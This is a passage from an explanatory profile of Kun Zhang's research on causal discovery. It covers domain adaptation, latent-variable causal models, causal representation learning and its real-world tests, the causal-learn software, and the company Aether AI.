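In 2013 Zhang relied on background knowledge to decide which part of the distribution had changed. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) tried to learn this from the data. Their method uses labelled data from source domains, usually at least two, and unlabelled data from the target domain to predict a label for each target example.

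It first learns a graph of the label and the inputs, using an adapted version of CD-NOD. Each mechanism that changes gets an extra variable, θ, which has one value in each domain. In the clinic example, θ could be the share of patients who are sick. The θ variables are independent of one another, so the method can model each change separately. If the changes in two neighbouring variables depend on each other in both directions, the method merges the variables into one.

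Neural networks then learn how each mechanism varies with its θ. In the target domain, the method estimates which values of θ best explain the unlabelled inputs. It predicts a label y for an input x by averaging over those values:

P(y | x, target data) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | target data) dθ

The networks generate artificial labelled data for the target domain, and an ordinary classifier learns from this data. The method has to adapt only the mechanisms of the label and its direct effects, which saves work when there are many inputs.

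The averaging also helps when the target data do not determine θ. In the clinic example, a 34% positive rate could mean that more patients are sick or that the test is less accurate. If the share of sick patients has varied widely between earlier clinics while the test's accuracy has hardly varied, more disease is the more likely explanation. The paper calls this "soft" identifiability. The resulting estimate is informed by the earlier clinics, but it can still be wrong if the new clinic is unusual.

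The graph doesn't have to be causal. For example, if patients choose a clinic according to how severe their symptoms are, P(symptoms) differs between clinics while P(disease | symptoms) stays the same. The right graph for prediction then has an arrow from symptoms to disease, even though the disease causes the symptoms. Zhang and his co-authors adopted this looser kind of graph partly because, as they write, finding true causal relations from observational data is "notoriously difficult".

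They tested the method on three tasks with real data. The first was to locate a device in a hallway from the strength of Wi-Fi signals, which drift over time. The second was to identify lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, in patients whose cells had no labels. The third was to recognise digits in one collection of images after learning from others. The table gives the accuracy of their method and of the best competing method on each task.

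| Target domain | Graph method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, first period | 70.8% | 46.8% |
| Wi-Fi, second period | 84.5% | 48.7% |
| Wi-Fi, third period | 83.0% | 43.6% |
| Blood cells, 3 source patients | 96.8% | 95.7% |
| Blood cells, 5 source patients | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 89.9% | 68.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.3% | 81.6% |

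The Wi-Fi gains are very large, but Zhang and colleagues note that this problem satisfies their assumptions, since the signals change while the graph stays much the same. On the blood cells, the method was only about one point better than a neural network trained on all the source patients together. For the digits, they assumed that the label causes the image instead of learning a graph, so these results support the modelling of changes but do not test the search for a graph.

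They also ran simulations on data generated from the kind of graph the method assumes. The method had the highest average accuracy with two, four and nine source domains. But they repeated each simulation only ten times, and just one of six comparisons with the two strongest competitors was significant at the 5% level.

### Do causal predictors generalise better?

Many researchers have hoped that a predictor using only the causes of the label will keep working in new settings. If a dataset includes all the direct causes, and their effect on the label never changes, such a predictor should still work no matter how the other variables change.

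In 2024 Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*). They work at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, where Zhang had helped develop the theory. For each task they selected the inputs that almost certainly cause the label, and a wider set that arguably do. They compared models trained on each set with models trained on all the inputs.

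The models with all the inputs had the best accuracy in new domains in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally fell no more than that of the causal models when they moved to a new domain. In seven tasks the strictly causal models did little more than predict the most common label, which is not surprising, since some of them had few inputs, such as 5 out of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. In all five tasks with inputs that were clearly effects of the label, adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains.

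This is strong evidence against discarding non-causal inputs from ordinary tables of personal data. It does not test Zhang's method, which uses effects of the label as well as causes and adapts to unlabelled data from the new domain. Nastl and Hardt's models were not given such data. Their results for inputs that are effects of the label are in line with his approach.

Nastl and Hardt's results for causal discovery are more worrying for Zhang. The PC algorithm returned any causes of the label in only 4 of 14 tasks, and in one of these it listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt reasonably regard that number as a result of unemployment. Zhang's 2020 method uses similar tests to learn its graph. A reversed arrow may do little harm in that graph, which need not be causal, but a missing line could cause the method to leave out a useful input.

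Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the theory's assumptions had failed in these data. They looked at three of the tasks in which the causal models lagged furthest behind. Many of the supposedly causal inputs, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations with the label, while many non-causal inputs had stable ones. Either some inputs had been misclassified as causal or non-causal, or there were unmeasured confounders. They also built an artificial example in which the non-causal relations reverse in the new domain and the causal predictor does better, but this does not show that such reversals are common. Nastl and Hardt had already written that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data.

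Causal knowledge also tends to be most useful after a large shift. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) found in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can reveal a causal advantage only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression when an analyst has a few labelled examples from the new domain. The analyst uses them to choose between predictors trained on older data, each with a different set of possibly stable inputs. They proved that causal knowledge can greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the predictors differ enough in how well they do in the new domain. If the predictors differ by less than roughly log(number of predictors)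 divided by the number of labelled examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit causal knowledge. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between the predictors.

Zhang's method has no labels from the new domain to correct it, so it depends heavily on its assumptions. The same graph must hold in every domain, its mechanisms must change independently, and the new domain must differ from the old ones in ways already seen among them. With two source domains, as in the Wi-Fi tests, the data show each changing mechanism in only two states. Kostin and colleagues report that adaptation methods based on structural assumptions can suffer from "label flipping" when those assumptions fail. In a clinic, such a method would class sick patients as healthy and vice versa. The unlabelled data might not reveal this mistake, but a few confirmed diagnoses would.

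## Finding hidden causes: Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI

LiNGAM and the PC algorithm need data on every confounder, and few data sets are that complete. A psychologist who studies exhaustion among teachers, for example, can't measure it directly and relies on their answers to a questionnaire. Much of Zhang's work since 2020 aims to recover such latent variables, and the causal arrows between them, from the measured variables they affect.

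### Making a latent variable cancel out

Feng Xie developed one such method with Zhang and others while visiting Carnegie Mellon. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, look for combinations of measured variables in which the latent part cancels. Suppose that a latent variable L affects three measured variables, each with its own independent noise:

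- X1 = 2L + E1
- X2 = 3L + E2
- X3 = L + E3

Then 3X1 − 2X2 = 3E1 − 2E2. This contains no L, so it is independent of X3, although neither X1 nor X2 alone is independent of X3.

An analyst doesn't know the weights 2 and 3 but can work them out from the data. The covariance of X1 with X3 is 2Var(L), and that of X2 with X3 is 3Var(L). Therefore, 3X1 − 2X2 and its multiples are the only combinations of X1 and X2 that are uncorrelated with X3.

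The generalized independent noise (GIN) condition applies this to groups of variables. It uses two groups of measured variables, Y and Z, and a weighted sum ωᵀY, with weights ω not all zero, that is uncorrelated with every variable in Z. The condition holds if ωᵀY is also independent of Z. The earlier Triad condition covered only the three-variable case. GIN also works when several latent variables influence the same measured variables.

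It can even give the direction of an arrow between two latent variables. In this invented example, workload W causes exhaustion T, with T = W + N, where W and N are independent and both have variance 1. Two questionnaire items measure each of them:

- A1 = W + E1 and A2 = W + E2
- B1 = T + E3 and B2 = T + E4

A1 − B1 equals E1 − N − E3, which is independent of A2. When the roles of workload and exhaustion are swapped, the combination of B1 and A1 that is uncorrelated with B2 is B1 − 2A1, which equals N − W + E3 − 2E1. B2 equals W + N + E4, so it shares W and N with this combination. The contributions of W and N to the covariance cancel, but the two quantities are dependent unless W and N are Gaussian. The condition holds in only one direction, which shows that workload causes exhaustion.

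As in LiNGAM, the relations must be linear and free of loops, and the noise must be non-Gaussian. Each set of latent variables that act on the same measurements needs at least twice as many measurements as latent variables. The measured variables must not affect the latent ones. They also must not affect each other, a condition called purity that is easy to break, for example if answering one question influences the answer to the next. In *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (2026), Xia, Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that methods relying on purity may become invalid without it, and propose an alternative.

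Xie and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data from four causal structures. With 2,000 samples, it grouped the measurements correctly in all ten runs for three of the structures and in nine of ten for the hardest. A method based on the Triad condition failed in six of ten runs on the hardest structure. The simulated noise was very far from Gaussian, which makes dependence easier to detect than it may be in practice.

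They also used 28 measurements from Barbara Byrne's study of burnout in elementary school teachers. The algorithm put role conflict and decision making early in the causal order and personal accomplishment last, much as Byrne had concluded. The groups are less convincing, because self-esteem shares a group with emotional exhaustion, and the last group has only three measurements for three latent variables, while the method's assumptions require six.

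### How much the data leave open

Haoyue Dai, a member of Zhang's group, led a study of what linear, non-Gaussian data can reveal without restrictions on where latent variables may sit in the causal graph, and presented it as a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) defines two graphs as equivalent if they can produce exactly the same set of distributions over the measured variables. No method can choose between equivalent graphs from such data alone, so the best possible answer is the whole class of equivalent graphs.

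Latent variables add extra sources that ordinary ICA can't separate. A version called overcomplete ICA can, in principle, recover the weights up to the order and scale of the sources. Two graphs are therefore equivalent if they allow the same weights, but checking this directly takes far too long.

Researchers had usually compared graphs by counting the separate paths from one set of variables to another. Changing one arrow can alter many of these counts in ways that are hard to predict. Dai and colleagues instead count how many variables in one set can pair off with variables in another, each along a single arrow or with itself. They call this count an edge rank and show that it carries the same information as the path counts. The mathematics was outside the group's expertise, according to MBZUAI's *Solving a fundamental problem in causal discovery* (2026), so Dai wrote to specialists in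 graph theory. Immanuel Albrecht, at the FernUniversität in Hagen, replied and became a co-author.

They used edge ranks to prove that reversing loops and adding or deleting certain arrows can turn a graph into any equivalent graph. For three measured and two latent variables, the 480,640 graphs in which neither latent variable is redundant form only 783 equivalence classes, an average of more than 600 graphs per class.

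Dai and colleagues also tried two earlier methods that Zhang had helped develop on graphs that could violate the methods' assumptions. Both methods got more than half of the arrows wrong even though they were given perfect answers to the statistical tests they use, so more data would not have corrected the errors.

Their algorithm, glvLiNG, did better than existing methods on simulated data from dense graphs but worse on sparse ones. They describe it as a proof of concept, and it relies on overcomplete ICA, which is known to be inefficient in practice. The equivalence theorem does not depend on the algorithm's performance.

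They then returned to the 14 Hong Kong stocks that Zhang and Chan had studied in 2006. The new algorithm allows for hidden common causes and feedback loops, two of the main reasons to doubt the old graph. MBZUAI reports that it found a class of more than 19,000 graphs with two latent variables, one of which seems to represent shared ownership. Large banks were again among the causes and property companies among the effects. This does not independently confirm the old result, because the data set is the same. The method also still assumes that the relations were linear and did not change over five and a half years. But the size of the class shows much more clearly how little daily returns can reveal about the causal structure.

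### From pixels to causes

Unlike a questionnaire item, a single pixel in a photograph has almost no meaning. Zhang points out in MBZUAI's *More than meets the eye* (2024) that pixels also don't cause one another. They reflect the light and the objects in front of the camera. Causal representation learning means recovering such latent causal variables, and the relations among them, from raw data such as images or time series.

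The latent variables z produce the image x through x = g(z), where the function g is unknown and nonlinear. Recovering z from x is the problem of nonlinear ICA, which has many false solutions, and it is harder here because causally related variables are not independent.

Changes in the data can rule out false solutions. Suppose that the true signals, a and b, are independent and Gaussian with the same variance. Then a + b and a − b are also independent, and we cannot tell from the data which pair is the true one. The covariance of a + b and a − b is Var(a) − Var(b). If a becomes more variable in another setting but b does not, the false pair becomes correlated there, while a and b remain independent.

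Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, combine this idea with the order of events in time. Zhang is the last author. Their method, LEAP, assumes that each latent variable depends on earlier latent variables and on its own independent noise. They prove identifiability for two versions:

| | General version | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
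| Effect of the past | Any sufficiently smooth function | Weighted sums of earlier values |
| Noise | Its distribution changes between labelled settings | Unchanging, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian |
| Further condition | With n latent variables, 2n + 1 settings that differ enough | At one time lag or more, the matrix of weights is invertible |

In both versions, x must determine z exactly, and every effect must take at least one time step. Unlimited data would then determine the latent variables, except for their order and an invertible transformation of each. For example, LEAP might recover temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, but not a mixture of temperature and pressure. Since causes come before effects, conditional independences determine the arrows.

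LEAP extends the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each observation into a few numbers, the estimated latent variables, and another rebuilds the observation from them. A third network uses the present and past values of these variables to calculate the noise that must have entered at each step. Training penalises poor reconstructions and noise terms that depend on one another. The general version also fits a separate noise distribution for each setting.

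On simulated data with eight latent variables, the average correlation between true and estimated variables was 0.98 for both versions. A standard autoencoder scored 0.45 on the data for the general version and 0.50 on the data for the linear one. Yao and colleagues also tested data that deliberately violated their assumptions. Gaussian noise or effects within a single time step clearly worsened the linear version's results, while causal relations that changed between settings had a smaller effect. The theorem requires 17 settings for eight latent variables, but 15 worked about as well as 20.

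The results on public data sets are harder to judge. LEAP recovered pedestrians' horizontal position, vertical position and size from their outlines in video. But these three variables were almost independent, and an older method that assumes independence did nearly as well. Balls connected by springs were a better test of causal structure, and LEAP correctly found which balls were connected. Nobody knows the true latent variables for motion-capture recordings of a person walking, so the researchers could only check whether those results looked sensible.

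Zhang's group has continued to relax these assumptions. Zijian Li gave a talk at ICLR 2025 on effects within a single time step, according to the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group. In 2024 Zhang was first author of a study that uses differences between several distributions, without running experiments or assuming a particular form for the relations. He told MBZUAI that he would like to apply the method to brain scans, which can change from one day to the next in the same patient.

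### Tests on a light tunnel and in simulated scenes

Researchers in this field usually test their methods on artificial data that fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several sensors and a camera. They set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the five causes behind every image.

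They chose one method from each of three families, and all three failed to recover the causes consistently.

- A contrastive method, which compares data from different interventions, had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true causes. On simulated images of the same tunnel, without the camera noise, it reached 0.89.
- A multiview method, which compares different measurements of the same event, recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of its inputs was an almost perfect reading of an angle.
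- CITRIS, which learns from sequences, did badly on the real images and almost as badly on the simulated ones.

The information was there, because a network trained with the right answers could read all five settings from the images.

Gamella and colleagues did not test any of Zhang's methods. Of the methods they tested, CITRIS is the closest to LEAP, but unlike LEAP, it needs information about which cause the experimenter changed at each step. The failure of the contrastive method may be more relevant, because both that method and LEAP's theory treat each image as an exact function of its causes. Gamella and colleagues attributed the failure to noise in the real images, which breaks this assumption. The tunnel experiments could not test assumptions about how causes affect one another, since the experimenters chose those relations.

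Zhang is also, again, the last author of a paper that introduces a harder test. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames of simulated scenes, including physics, robots and traffic. The simulators record the true causes, and users can change the causal structure to satisfy or violate a method's assumptions.

MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality* (2025) reports that existing methods did poorly when the scenes did not fit their assumptions. In still images, the methods picked up some information about the causes but had trouble separating them, and in video their scores were even lower. The article does not name the methods, so it gives no score for LEAP. When the researchers added enough different settings to a scene with a cylinder and a spring, the scores rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Someone working with real data cannot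 control the settings this way, and may not know how many latent variables there are or whether the settings differ enough.

### The group, its software and a company

CLeaR stands for Causal Learning and Reasoning, the name of both Zhang's research group and a conference. He said in MBZUAI's *Creating certainty through uncertainty* (2022) that the conference was meant to promote causal thinking in AI, because traditional machine learning largely overlooked it. The conference was first held in April 2022, and PMLR published the *Proceedings of the Fifth Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning* in July 2026.

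The group works on applications as well as theory. Its team came first in three of the four tasks in a 2022 competition on finding causal relations in education data, and second in the fourth. Two graduate students, Shaoan Xie and Lingjing Kong, work on image generators. Kong told Johnson that a model may struggle to draw a peacock eating ice cream if that combination never appeared in its training data. The students want models to learn the separate concepts and the structure that lets people combine them. It is difficult to say how much Zhang himself has published, because ML Anthology's list of 259 publications under *Zhang, Kun* seems to include papers by other researchers with the same name.

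In November 2021 the group released causal-learn, a free Python package. PyPI's *causal-learn* describes several families of methods in it, including ones that use independence tests, score whole graphs by how well they fit, or assume a form for the mechanism, as LiNGAM does. A researcher can try several methods on the same data without programming each one. An online version followed in June 2026. The group calls it an "agentic platform", a term for software in which AI agents carry out a task in several steps.

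Biwei Huang, who developed CD-NOD with Zhang, defended her doctorate in July 2022 and became an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego that autumn. She later founded Aether AI, a San Diego company that wants robots to use what it calls causal world models to predict the effects of their actions. In June 2026 Aether AI (2026) announced a $20 million seed round led by the investor MPCi. The company names Zhang, Spirtes, Glymour, Schölkopf and the computer scientist Judea Pearl as members of its advisory network.

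The company Zhang advises also partly funds his Carnegie Mellon group, which now calls itself the CLeaR-Aether Group and lists Huang alongside its four professors. The group's page does not give the amount.

Aether AI reports that its methods use data 20–30% more efficiently on selected robot tasks, though the announcement does not identify the tasks or the methods used for comparison. The Next Web's *The bet against bigger models* notes that $20 million is small beside the billions going into rival laboratories. Aether AI also calls Huang the creator of causal-learn. She is the second of nine authors on Zheng, Huang and colleagues' *Causal-learn*. Zhang is the last, and Shohei Shimizu, who introduced LiNGAM, is also an author.

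### What Zhang has said about AI

Zhang became interested in causality as a doctoral student, when, he recalls, the prevailing view in machine learning was to "just focus on correlation". He told MBZUAI in 2022 that this made no sense to him, partly because "whenever we deploy AI systems, human society can be changed", and he argued that this process must be fully understood. In the same interview he called causality "an essential component of artificial intelligence that is interpretable, transparent, and trustworthy".

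On his homepage, Zhang lists "explainable, trustworthy, and controllable AI from a causal perspective" among his research interests. He does not define "controllable" there, but in his group's work on images it means that a user can change one part of a picture, such as the colour of a shirt, without changing anything else. He does not give views on AI risk, alignment or regulation on his homepage or in these interviews.

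He has said much more about automating science. "Newton discovered F = ma and Einstein discovered E = mc2," he told MBZUAI in 2024, and asked how machines could gain similar abilities. A year later he told Johnson that his "dream" was a platform that would take in all the available data and propose hidden causes. It would suggest what entities should exist, what they look like, and how to measure and manipulate them. He mentioned health care, the climate and the stock market as possible uses.

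His group's methods can suggest that a latent variable exists and show what it affects, but people still have to work out what it is. In the stock data, researchers recognised shared ownership because they already knew which companies owned one another. A cause nobody had thought of would be much harder to recognise, and researchers would still need a way to measure it and an experiment to test it.
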